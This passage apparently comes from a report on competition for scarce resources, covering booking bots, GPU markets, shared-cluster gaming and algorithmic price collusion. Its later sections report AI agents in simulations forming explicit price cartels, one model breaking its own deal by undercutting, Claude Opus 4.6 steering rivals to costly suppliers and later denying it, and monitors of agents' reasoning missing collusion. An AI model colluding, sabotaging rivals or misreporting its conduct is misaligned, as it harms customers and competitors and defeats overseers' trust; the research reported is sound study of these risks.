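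The agent still does harm, because it will usually beat a person to a cancelled slot and its checks use up capacity that everyone shares. The British site is open from 6am to 11:40pm, long enough for 12,720 checks a day at that rate. If 10,000 learners had such an agent, the site would receive 127 million checks a day, more than the 94 million requests on its busiest day in September 2025. Once every learner had one, none would have an advantage, but the site would still have to handle the traffic. An agent that checked every ten minutes would put much less load on the site, but it would lose slots to agents that checked more often.

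DVSA's terms forbid all automated searching, whether by resellers or ordinary learners. That is understandable, since both produce much the same traffic on its website. But DVSA's *Driving test appointments* also tells learners that most centres have no waiting list, that DVSA can't notify them when a slot comes free, and that they should keep checking. It is not surprising that people want to automate the checking.

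A daily draw would make constant checking pointless, because an agent could enter its owner once and wait for the result. Another option is to let people register once and invite small groups to book as slots become available. British Columbia and Singapore did this in the pandemic, according to *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024), and Singapore avoided surges on its booking site. Speed then matters only within each group. In August 2026, an instructor suggested a queue for each test centre. DVSA replied that this would be a significant change and would need careful thought about fairness and how it would work across the country.

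## Competition for computing capacity

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that train and run most AI models, and in 2026 buyers often can't get as many as they want. Someone who wants to rent a few for an afternoon may have to keep checking a website until another customer gives some up.

There are four main ways to get computing power. The largest buyers sign contracts for several years. Smaller buyers rent machines on demand, by the hour or minute, at a posted price. Providers also sell spare machines at a lower price as spot capacity, which they can take back. Many universities and companies run shared clusters, where jobs queue until a program called a scheduler assigns them capacity.

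| Way of getting capacity | Who gets it when it is scarce | What one buyer can do to another at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year contract | Whoever the seller signed with earlier | Almost nothing |
| On demand | Usually whoever asks first | Ask more often, or keep machines it isn't using |
| Spot | On Amazon until 2017, the highest bidders | Outbid a rival and end its job |
| Shared cluster | Whoever the scheduler's rules favor | Overstate its needs or importance |

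Contracts still affect other buyers because they leave less capacity to rent. *Supported Cloud Instances*, from the AI company Clarifai's documentation, lists NVIDIA's H100, B200 and B300 chips as available by reservation, not automatically on demand. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, says that new accounts at the big providers often start with a quota of zero for the best chips, and that a region may be sold out even after the provider raises the quota.

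### Shortages and prices in 2026

NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% in a year, and demand still exceeded supply. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts in November that customers were renewing leases on its older Hopper chips, which include the H100, at up to twice the original price (王 and 谭, 2026, *直击英伟达财报电话会*). Rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Kress explained that running AI models had become so much cheaper that people used them far more.

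Hourly GPU rents change quickly. An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to data from the trading platform Ornn (reported in 정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). In mid-October, an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). By 28 November, a B200 cost $9.52, up 4.7% in a week, and a B300 cost $10.85, down 5.7% (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

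Around the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, so the shortage may be easing for some chips but not others. Interference does less harm when servers are unsold, because a buyer who loses one machine can rent another.

In October, the typical advertised price of an H100 was higher than what buyers were actually paying, which suggests that GPUs, unlike many concert tickets, don't sell below their market value. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples. If it is right, there was little profit in grabbing on-demand machines to resell.

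### When asking costs almost nothing

Suppose a provider divides spare capacity among agents in proportion to the number of requests each sends. The capacity is worth V in total and each request costs its sender c. An agent that sends x requests while its rivals send y gets x/(x + y) of the capacity. One more request is worth about Vy/(x + y)² to it, so it keeps sending until that falls to c. If N identical agents all do this, each sends

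V(N − 1)/(N²c)

requests. When V is $100, c is a tenth of a cent and there are ten agents, each sends 9,000.

| Agents | Requests from each | Requests in total | What each keeps after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 50,000 | $25 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 80,000 | $4 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 90,000 | $1 |
| 100 | 990 | 99,000 | $0.01 |

With ten agents, each spends $9 on 9,000 requests and gets $10 worth of capacity. If each had sent one request, they would have got the same capacity for almost nothing. But an agent that sent one request while the others each sent 9,000 would get a share worth about a tenth of a cent. An agent with no rivals would need only one request, so the other 8,999 are useful only because they shrink the other agents' shares.

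The agents spend the same amount when requests get cheaper. If c falls to a thousandth of a cent, each agent sends 900,000 requests and still spends $9. As c approaches zero, the number of requests the provider has to answer grows without limit. If each answer costs the provider a hundredth of a cent, the provider's bill rises from $9 to $900, nine times what the capacity is worth.

The waste depends on how an agent's costs rise with the number of requests it sends. According to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), if every request costs the same, N agents in a contest like this one together spend (N − 1)/N of the prize, or 90% with ten agents. If each agent's total cost rises with the square of the number of requests it sends, ten agents together spend only 45%. A provider could reduce the waste in this way by charging more for each additional request.

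Rules that disproportionately favor the agent that sends the most requests make things worse. Under a proportional rule, an agent that doubles its requests doubles its odds against each rival. A result in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that if doubling requests instead multiplies those odds by about 2.16 or more, ten competing agents end up with no net gain.

A cap on each agent's requests would help more than a fee. With a limit of 100 requests, each agent would spend ten cents and still get capacity worth $10. But an agent that opened ten accounts could send 1,000 requests, and would get more than half of the capacity if its nine rivals obeyed the cap. Multiple accounts also limit how well ticket draws work.

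### Programs that wait for a free GPU

Cloud providers don't normally divide machines by counting requests, but the model fits programs that poll, meaning they repeatedly check whether a machine is free. If they check at random moments, each program's chance of being first to see a free machine equals its share of all the checks.

Some customers use such programs. In *Script to automate listing available instances and starting an instance?*, a new customer of the GPU cloud Lambda asks other users for a script that will find a machine and start it, because an overloaded platform "isn't rare". Another developer spent an hour with an AI coding tool building a program that polls Lambda and starts a machine as soon as one is available, but after six hours it hadn't found one.

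These are scripted bots, each looking for a machine its owner wants to use, so they crowd one another but don't interfere with one another. There seem to be no public figures on how many there are or how much of the clouds' traffic they produce. Bot use on the British driving test site is much better documented.

Holding a cloud machine also costs more than holding a concert seat, because the customer starts paying when the machine starts. At October's transaction price, leaving an eight-GPU machine idle for eight hours would cost about $175. That should deter someone who only wants to keep the machine from others. But a customer who took six hours to find a machine might well pay $175 to avoid searching again in the morning.

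### Padding jobs on a shared cluster

Users of a company's shared cluster often don't pay for the capacity they are allocated. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a 2011 paper by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives two real examples of how users can game such a system. A search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, say 80% of the time. Some users reached the target by running busy-loops, code that occupies a processor without producing anything. At a cloud provider with separate limits for two kinds of task, users found that the limit for one kind was low, so they disguised those tasks as the other kind.

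Busy-loops interfere with other users much as holding unpaid seats does. The loop benefits the user only by keeping a machine that the company would otherwise have given to somebody else. Disguising tasks is more like evading a purchase limit.

A scheduler's rules determine whether users gain by lying to it. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ana's tasks needs one processor and 4 gigabytes, while each of Ben's needs three processors and 1 gigabyte. One rule gives each of them half of everything and lets them trade at market prices. Ghodsi and colleagues propose another rule, dominant resource fairness, which equalizes each user's largest share of any resource. Here, that makes Ana's share of the memory equal to Ben's share of the processors.

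| Rule | Tasks if both are honest | Tasks if Ben claims to need 2 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal halves, then trade | Ana 4.1, Ben 1.6 | Ana 3.6, Ben 1.8 |
| Dominant resource fairness | Ana 3, Ben 2 | Ana 3, Ben 2 |

Under the trading rule, Ben's lie increases the work he completes by 10% and reduces Ana's by 12%, while the extra memory he claimed goes unused. Under dominant resource fairness, the same lie changes nothing. If he instead claimed to need four processors per task, he would complete only 1.5 tasks.

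A later paper, *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021), proves that under a related rule, users whose needs change over time can't gain by overstating those needs, even if they act as a group.

Lying may be hard to exploit even without such protection. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance Through Proportional Fairness* (2014) points out that the best lie depends on how many other jobs are running, which a user usually can't see. That is a good argument about finely tuned lies like Ben's, but the users with busy-loops needed to know only the target.

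Users can also exaggerate how urgent their work is. *Tycoon* describes a simulation of 100 users who attach a priority to each task. When priorities were free, self-interested users gave every task the highest one. This did little harm while the cluster had room, but the value of the completed work fell to zero once the cluster was full. When users had to pay for priority out of a limited income, the value stayed high. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* adds that users who exaggerate give honest users a reason to do the same.

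*A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* also finds that a system of budgets can be efficient and fair once users have settled on their best bids. It assumes users always have more work to run and that sharing a machine doesn't slow anyone down.

### A cluster that held auctions

Budgets worked less smoothly with real people. From December 2004, researchers from several institutions shared a network of 148 small wireless sensors at Intel. In hourly auctions, they bid virtual currency for the number of sensors and hours they wanted, and the system accepted the highest bids per sensor-hour first. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes four months of use by 11 research projects.

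The system sold time up to 72 hours ahead. Before a conference deadline, all 72 hours were taken, and new time became available one hour at a time. Someone who wanted 32 hours had to wait until 32 hours were free, but a bid for 16 could win after 16 hours, however low it was. Users noticed and asked for shorter and shorter periods, down to two hours, which made it harder for anyone to run a long experiment.

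The operators changed the rules on 29 March 2005 to prevent this. Four days later, a user found another way to win. A rival had bid 1,590 units for 97 sensors for 32 hours, or about 0.51 per sensor-hour. The user wanted the same 97 sensors for four hours and split the request into three bids:

| Bid | Sensors | Units offered | Units per sensor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 130 | 0.81 |
| Second | 24 | 5 | 0.05 |
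| Third | 33 | 1 | 0.01 |

The first bid beat the rival's and won 40 sensors. Everyone else at the time needed all 97, so the other 57 were useless to them and the two small bids won those almost for free. The user paid 136 units in total, or 0.35 per sensor-hour, a price at which a single honest bid would have lost.

This is one of the clearest examples of interference on a shared cluster, because the first bid worked by breaking up what the rivals needed. It also affected all of them at once. But the example involves one user in a small research community spending virtual money. Ng and colleagues proposed replacing the rule that allowed this with one that compares whole combinations of bids.

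### Outbidding a running job

Until late 2017, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sold its spare machines by auction. Each customer named the most it would pay, and the price was the highest bid that AWS couldn't fill. When machines ran short, AWS ended the jobs of the lowest bidders first.

Suppose a firm has bid 50 cents an hour for each of Amazon's ten spare machines of some type and is running jobs on all of them. A rival then bids 60 cents an hour for each of the ten. Amazon ends the firm's jobs and charges the rival 50 cents an hour per machine, because that is now the highest unfilled bid. The rival would have paid the same if it had bid $5.

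A very high bid therefore protected a customer against interruption at little extra cost, as long as nobody else bid that high. When several customers did, the price could jump to the level of their bids. DatacenterDynamics quotes a description of this as a "game of chicken" in which prices reached about 1,000 times their normal level, until Amazon capped them at ten times the on-demand price.

These bids harmed other customers, but mostly as a side effect. Customers couldn't see each other's bids, so they couldn't easily single out a particular rival. To keep a rival off the machines, a firm had to rent them itself the whole time, and the rival could still move to another type of machine or another region. Blocking a rival this way was expensive unless the firm wanted the machines anyway.

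AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017) explains that in November 2017 Amazon began setting spot prices itself, adjusting them gradually according to long-term supply and demand. Customers can still name a maximum price, but a higher maximum no longer sets the price for everyone else. This removed the reason for the bidding wars, though the machines remained just as scarce.

After Amazon changed its spot pricing in 2017, customers could also no longer treat a rising price as a warning that they might soon lose their machines. According to DatacenterDynamics, a company called AutoScalr found the new price predictable but could no longer tell when a machine "was going to go away". Customers also have to trust the seller more. *Deconstructing the 2017 Changes to AWS Spot Market Pricing* (Baughman, Caton and colleagues, 2019) compared the market before and after the change,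 and included artificial manipulation among the possible features of Amazon's pricing.

### Rival miners on hijacked servers

The most direct competition for computing power is between criminals who break into badly protected servers and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The criminals keep the earnings, while the server's owner pays for the electricity. Many criminals scan the internet for the same weaknesses, so two mining programs often end up on one server.

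Since at least 2018, security researchers have found cryptocurrency mining programs that search a server for known rivals and shut them down. Some then fix the vulnerability they used to get in, so that other attackers can't use it.

The answers to all four questions favor interference. The server's processor has limited capacity, so whatever one miner loses is available to the other. The rival runs on the same machine, where it is often easy to attack. A server seldom has more than a few miners, so the winner keeps most of the gain. The penalty hardly matters, because the victim is a criminal who won't go to the police and the attacker was already breaking the law.

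If two programs split a processor evenly, removing one doubles the other's income. A criminal has to write the code for this only once to use it on thousands of servers. These programs are scripted bots, and it was their owners who thought of removing rivals. AI agents on a shared server have the same opportunity, because a program that can stop other programs doesn't have to outbid or outperform them.

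### Do large buyers reserve capacity to keep rivals out?

By September 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $517 billion of computing power and OpenAI to about $750 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Some of these purchases could be partly defensive. A company that has fixed the prices it pays for years doesn't pay more when hourly rents rise, but a rival that rents by the month does. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, a large buyer could raise its rivals' costs by more than its own.

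There is little evidence that AI companies buy computing capacity to keep it from rivals. In May 2026 xAI, which makes its own AI models, announced a deal to provide a huge amount of capacity to Anthropic, and it made a similar deal with Google. A company trying to keep computing power from its rivals wouldn't rent it to two of them. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks the reasons for the deals may include xAI's parent company preparing to sell shares to the public.

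Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that it counted peak-hour use more heavily against its subscribers' limits. A company with such a shortage has a clear reason to reserve more capacity.

Hoarding would also be expensive. At October's price, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for a year would cost about $2.4 billion in rent paid or forgone, and the hoarder's remaining rivals would share the benefit. NVIDIA also makes it harder to stockpile new chips. Kress said the company charges customers the same price and, before shipping, checks that they have a building ready and the money to finish the project. For some customers with weaker credit, it also checks whether anyone has agreed to buy the computing power.

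The evidence better fits the simpler explanation that large buyers expect to need the capacity they reserve. They may still reserve too much, because a company that fears a shortage may order extra, much as British learner drivers booked tests far from home. If many companies do this, their orders can cause the shortage they feared.

Outsiders can't tell whether a company ordered chips as a precaution or to keep them from rivals. Better evidence of hoarding would be a company leaving large numbers of chips idle and refusing to rent them out at the market price, or internal documents showing that keeping chips from rivals was a reason for an order. There is no public example of either among the large AI companies, but their contracts are mostly secret, so the lack of examples isn't strong evidence that hoarding never happens.

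### Do AI agents buy computing power?

As of 2026, AI agents can rent computing capacity, but it is unclear how often they do. The documentation for a Nous Research agent includes the company's *Lambda Labs Gpu Cloud*, a set of instructions for using Lambda's machines. Apify's *GPU Hunter*, a tool that compares GPU prices at three providers and is designed partly for AI agents, had six users in total. Neither is evidence that agents compete with one another for machines, and people still negotiate the largest contracts.

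If agents start renting machines regularly, they will probably compete first in the on-demand market, where a machine is ready within minutes without negotiation. An agent whose task has stalled for lack of a GPU could write its own polling program, or keep a machine running between jobs in case it couldn't get another. Either could harm rivals without the agent intending it. The owner would find idle machines hard to notice, because the bill for eight GPUs overnight is the same whether or not they were used.

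## Pricing programs that collude instead of fighting

Unlike two agents that want the same GPU, two sellers that want the same customers can share them and both keep prices above the competitive level. Each seller earns more than it would in a price war, and customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have no agreement. Sellers that do agree form a cartel, which is usually illegal.

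A seller that profits from collusion has less reason to attack its rivals. But collusion lasts only if each seller expects the others to retaliate when it cuts its price.

### What restraint is worth

Suppose two vending machines stand side by side. Their owners buy drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and 100 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheaper machine, as long as the price is no more than $2.15. If the prices are equal, each machine gets half the customers.

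| Situation | First seller's daily profit | Second seller's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.15 | $32.50 | $32.50 |
| First charges $2.14, second $2.15 | $64.00 | $0 |
| Both charge $1.50 | $0 | $0 |
| First charges $2.15, second's machine is broken | $65.00 | $0 |

By charging $2.14, the first seller gains $31.50 today. The second sees the lower price and may cut its own to $1.50 from tomorrow on, which costs the first $32.50 on every later day. Restraint pays when

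d ≥ G/(G + L)

where G is the one-day gain from undercutting, L the loss on each later day and d the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Here d has to be at least 0.49. Almost any business is that patient, since even at 10% interest a year, tomorrow's dollar is worth more than 99.9 cents today.

Restraint is more likely to fail when the punishment is weak or late. If the second seller forgives after one day of low prices, d must be at least 0.97. If it takes a week to notice the cut, the threshold is 0.90. With ten sellers the threshold is also 0.90, because each earns only $6.50 a day from restraint and could take all the customers by undercutting. A seller who undercuts on the last day of trading can't be punished. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's sabotage experiment, the benefit of messaging likewise disappeared in the final round.

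Pricing programs remove most of the delay in matching a rival's price cut. If the second machine matches a cut within a minute, the first gains only about two cents from it. Fast price matching can therefore keep prices high by making discounts pointless, even though it looks like fierce competition.

### Posters and rents

In 2015 the US Justice Department brought its first criminal case over price fixing in an online marketplace. David Topkins, an executive at a poster company, had conspired with other sellers to fix the prices of certain posters on Amazon Marketplace. He agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*. The law firm Cadwalader explains that the sellers used commercial software that sets prices in response to competitors' prices, following rules the seller chooses. The charge, quoted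 in PYMNTS's *Justice Department Pursues First Case Of Online Price Fixing*, was that they wrote code to make this software set prices "in conformity with this agreement".

In a related case, the Justice Department alleged that the sellers discussed prices first and then agreed which algorithms to use. The bots were scripted and carried out a plan that people had made. They probably made the plan easier to keep, because they would soon have matched the price of any seller who secretly undercut the others.

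The case against RealPage, the largest provider of rent-setting software for US apartment buildings, also concerned agreements between people, though software had a larger role. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's programs used confidential data from competing landlords, such as signed leases and expected occupancy, to recommend rents to each landlord. The government alleged that the landlords agreed to share this data and knew that the software would align their prices. It also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the software's normal calculations in ways that tended to raise rents.

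Fortune (2025) notes that landlords were free to ignore the recommendations. That weakens the comparison with a cartel, but rents could still rise if most landlords usually accepted the recommendations.

RealPage and the government proposed a settlement in November 2025, with these main terms:

| Part of the software | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Recommending rents | No confidential data from competing landlords, with limited exceptions |
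| Training its models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Local patterns | Existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state |
| Guardrails | Limits on rises and falls must be symmetrical, and each landlord chooses its own |
| Accepting recommendations | Landlords can always refuse, and each sets its own conditions for automatic acceptance |

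Most US leases last 12 months, so year-old data shows much less about what a competitor is charging now. The Justice Department says RealPage must also stop surveying landlords about their rents and help the government pursue the landlords it sued. A monitor will check compliance for three years, or up to 18 months longer if the government sees a need. The law firm Reed Smith says the settlement lasts seven years but could end after four.

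Renters brought separate lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

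RealPage's models learned from data how likely renters were to apply or renew. But the government's case rests on what people agreed to and how they designed the software, not on a strategy the software learned by itself.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

Amazon allegedly got rival stores to raise their prices without any agreement between them. The FTC's complaint, as quoted by GeekWire, describes a secret program called Project Nessie that predicted which products other online stores would charge more for if Amazon did. The program raised Amazon's prices on those products and kept them high after the other stores followed, earning Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. In April 2018, Amazon used it to set prices for more than 8 million items that customers bought for almost $194 million, according to Insurance Journal's *New FTC Court Filing* (2023). Amazon paused the program in 2019,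 but in 2022 an executive asked about using "old friend Nessie" again.

Amazon told Insurance Journal (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie and that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from making prices unsustainably low. Former employees described this problem in an account relayed by GeekWire. When Target held a sale, Amazon and other stores matched its prices, then kept them low after the sale ended because their programs were still matching one another.

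Amazon's explanation and the FTC's allegation could both be true. When programs only match each other's prices, prices can't rise until one program raises its own, and a program that predicts when the others will follow can safely go first. The same program could end an accidental price war or push prices above the competitive level.

If the FTC is right, people at Amazon planned the price increases and software carried them out. The other stores' programs only had to keep matching Amazon's prices, and their owners may not have known about Nessie.

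Nessie is one part of a larger case in which the FTC and a group of states claim that Amazon's pricing rules cost US consumers more than $11 billion a year. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that Judge John Chun is due to hear the case without a jury in Seattle from 29 March 2027, and that the two sides filed their latest pretrial answers on 25 November. The two sides have argued over whether to postpone the trial because a related one in California may start late, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

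### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence that pricing software may have learned to collude by itself comes from German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied its effect in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first released in 2020. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, in smaller steps and more quickly after a rival's change.

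In the 2020 version, margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors. They didn't rise at stations without competitors, so the software wasn't simply better at judging what drivers would pay. In areas with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did, which is about 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre.

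Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Such a delay would be expected if the programs were learning from each other's responses. But Assad and colleagues couldn't inspect the software, so they couldn't rule out that its designers had built in a preference for avoiding price wars. They had no evidence of an agreement between station owners.

### Price floors among AI agents

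In simulations, researchers can be sure that nobody told the programs to collude. Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2020, using learning algorithms that kept a score for each price in each situation and gradually favored the prices that earned the most. Two sellers using these algorithms learned to charge high prices and to punish price cuts. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the experiment and found that profits rose 86% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large.

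These algorithms needed millions of rounds of training, which would take more than a century for a shop that changed its prices hourly, whereas a language model can suggest a price floor on the first day.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents bought at the same wholesale price and were each told to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

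The agreements are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with the same costs would also end up charging the same price if they competed hard. The important measure is how far that price was above cost.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email each other. In a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol faced Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), who quotes TechCrunch.

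Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents emailed each other under pseudonyms, so Sol's competitors didn't know which model they were dealing with. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 (about $7,000) and Kimi K3 (about $3,200), according to the Japanese site TechFeed. A single round isn't enough to show how much Sol's undercutting of its rivals contributed to that result.

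Some models fix prices more readily than others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier Claude models had. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the later Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Newer or more capable models therefore don't necessarily collude less.

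These agents made explicit agreements. That should make their collusion easier to prosecute than tacit collusion learned in training, because courts already understand evidence such as an email proposing a price floor.

### Producing less to charge more

Sellers can also collude by restricting supply. In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price they all receive falls as total output rises. A firm that produces less therefore helps all its competitors.

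Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had language models run firms in such a market. The models chose how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting costs. They saw their own past decisions and profits, total production and the price, but not the formula that linked them. When they competed with each other, they produced less than competitive firms would, and the price sometimes reached twice the competitive level. (The abstract says 200% *above* that level, which would be three times, but the body of the paper says 200% *of* it.)

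A model that doesn't understand the market might also raise prices by producing too little by mistake. Deshpande and Jacobson give reasons to doubt this explanation. The models chose well when they faced programs that competed normally, and their investment decisions were much closer to the best ones than their production decisions were. In markets with firms of different sizes, the larger firms held back production while some small ones produced more than the competitive amount, so the models weren't all following a simple rule to produce less.

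Making the few largest firms choose their most profitable output, given what the others were doing, brought prices back to the competitive level. A regulator would find this rule hard to enforce because it would need to know each firm's costs and how buyers respond to prices.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

High prices in a simulation don't show that sellers would punish a rival for cutting its price. To test whether they would, Tran and Yu paused a market, copied it and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round. They kept the two versions otherwise as nearly identical as possible to see how the other seller responded and whether the cut was profitable.

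Even a seller that cares only about this round's profit will partly match a rival's price cut. In this game, where some customers stay with the more expensive seller, it lowers its own price by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

Tran and Yu trained small language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for profit, against several kinds of rival. One rival played tit-for-tat, copying the model's price from the previous round. Another undercut the model in about half the rounds. The model could deter this rival for ten rounds by starting a costly price war, which meant charging clearly less than both the competitive price and the rival's own price. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

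| Program | Price it settled on | Response to a forced cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained against its own copies | Near competitive | None | No clear effect |
| Model trained against tit-for-tat | About twice its cost | None | Yes |
| Model trained against the cheating rival | About twice its cost in most runs | Matched it in full | No, in four of nine runs |
| GPT-5.2 with no training for the game | High in two of eight sessions | Matched it in full | Unclear |

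The models in the second and third rows charged nearly the same prices and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But a single rival could have exploited the model trained against tit-for-tat by undercutting it, because that model had learned to avoid retaliation by not cutting prices but had never learned to retaliate itself.

The other model retaliated, but weakly. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money. None of the models learned to fight a price war, even though a war would have earned them more against the cheating rival. They hardly ever tried one, so there was nothing to reward in training. When the researchers made the models fight in one of every ten responses to cheating, the models learned to fight, but most did so only in situations similar to the ones they had practised in.

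In two of the nine runs against the cheating rival, copies of the trained model undercut each other until they were selling at cost or below. Anthropic saw a similar collapse in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Its agents, which could talk to each other, settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed one another at the same time. Agents that think alike may agree on a high price more easily, but they may also all abandon it for the same reason.

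The models' responses were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but some other models wrote about price wars and never punished anyone. Prosecutors who relied on an agent's written reasoning could therefore mistake a mention of a price war for a plan to start one. Tran and Yu also cite work by Lee and Park in which monitoring such reasoning failed to detect collusion.

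The models in these experiments were small, and a larger model or longer training might produce stronger punishment. The results suggest that AI agents can easily start colluding but often can't keep it going. Customers may still pay too much, because a high price costs them the same whether or not anyone enforces it.

### Collusion between bidders

Bidders collude by keeping prices low. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz had two learning algorithms bid against each other repeatedly. The algorithms learned to bid well below the item's value in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones.

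Suppose an ad slot is worth $1 to each of two programs and one bids 20 cents. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the other program does best by bidding just above 20 cents, say 25 cents. Both bids therefore stay low, and if an experiment pushes them up, they can easily settle at a low level again. In a second-price auction, any bid above 20 cents wins the slot for 20 cents, so nothing keeps the second program's bid low. Bids in first-price auctions became more competitive when the programs received the lowest bid that would have won, because they could then calculate the profit they had missed.

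An auctioneer thus faces a trade-off, because second-price rules make this kind of collusion harder but also allow vindictive bidding.

Advertisers can also collude without any learning, by bidding through a shared agency. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) analyses this. In the earlier example of a search page with two ad slots, three advertisers bid $6, $5 and $2 a click. If one agency bids for the first two, it can lower the second's bid from $5 to $2.01. The second keeps its slot, and the first pays $2.01 a click instead of $5.

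On 40 clicks, the first advertiser saves $119.60, almost exactly what it would have saved by draining the second advertiser's budget with 50 fake clicks. The agency's method costs nothing and doesn't hurt the second advertiser. The search engine loses instead, as its revenue falls from $240 to about $120 if the second advertiser gets 20 clicks.

The effect on real auctions seems smaller. Decarolis and Rovigatti estimated in 2021 that mergers among ad agencies had reduced Google's search ad revenue by about 11%. Software places many of these bids, but people chose to hire the same agency, and the agency decides how to bid.

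### Punishment is a kind of interference

The sellers in the vending machine example avoid a price war because each expects the other to start one if provoked. When the first seller cuts its price to $2.14, the second could match it and earn $32 a day, but it cuts to $1.50 and earns nothing. It gives up the $32 only to hurt the first seller, which may then raise its price again. By the test used for unpaid seat reservations, the deeper cut is interference because it would be pointless if it didn't hurt the rival, while matching the price is not, because it wins back customers.

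The FTC accuses Amazon of using this kind of punishment. Besides Nessie, its complaint describes a program that copied other stores' price changes, up or down, and so disciplined "rival retailers who dare to discount" (quoted by GeekWire). The law firm BCLP reports that the court let this claim go ahead. If the FTC is right, the program did harm by deterring other stores from offering discounts, because they knew Amazon would match them. The program still looks like ordinary competition because shoppers get a lower price whenever Amazon matches a discount.

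Punishing a cheater gets harder to organise as the number of sellers grows, because Konrad's sharing problem also applies to price wars. If the cheater gives in, all the colluding sellers benefit, no matter which of them started the war.

Collusion doesn't remove the reward for sabotage either, but it does halve it. In a price war, a seller that disabled the other machine would go from earning nothing to earning $65 a day. If both were charging $2.15, it would go from $32.50 to $65. Retaliation also deters sabotage less than it deters price cuts, because a seller has to show its low price to attract customers, while a saboteur can stay hidden.

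Claude Opus 4.6 both colluded with its competitors and undermined them in an earlier round of Vending-Bench Arena. According to Tangermann, in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers. Months later in the simulation, it denied having done so. The higher costs reduced its competitors' profit at the cartel price, but the price itself stayed the same, so they had no open attack to respond to.

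## Experiments that put AI agents in competition for shared resources

In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 could hurt its competitors only by giving them bad advice. Other experiments in 2026 let AI agents interfere directly with their rivals' work, and some agents did so without anyone suggesting it. None of these experiments took place in a real market, but they show how AI agents behave, whereas most evidence on tickets, ads and share trading concerns scripted bots and people.

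### Three agents on one server

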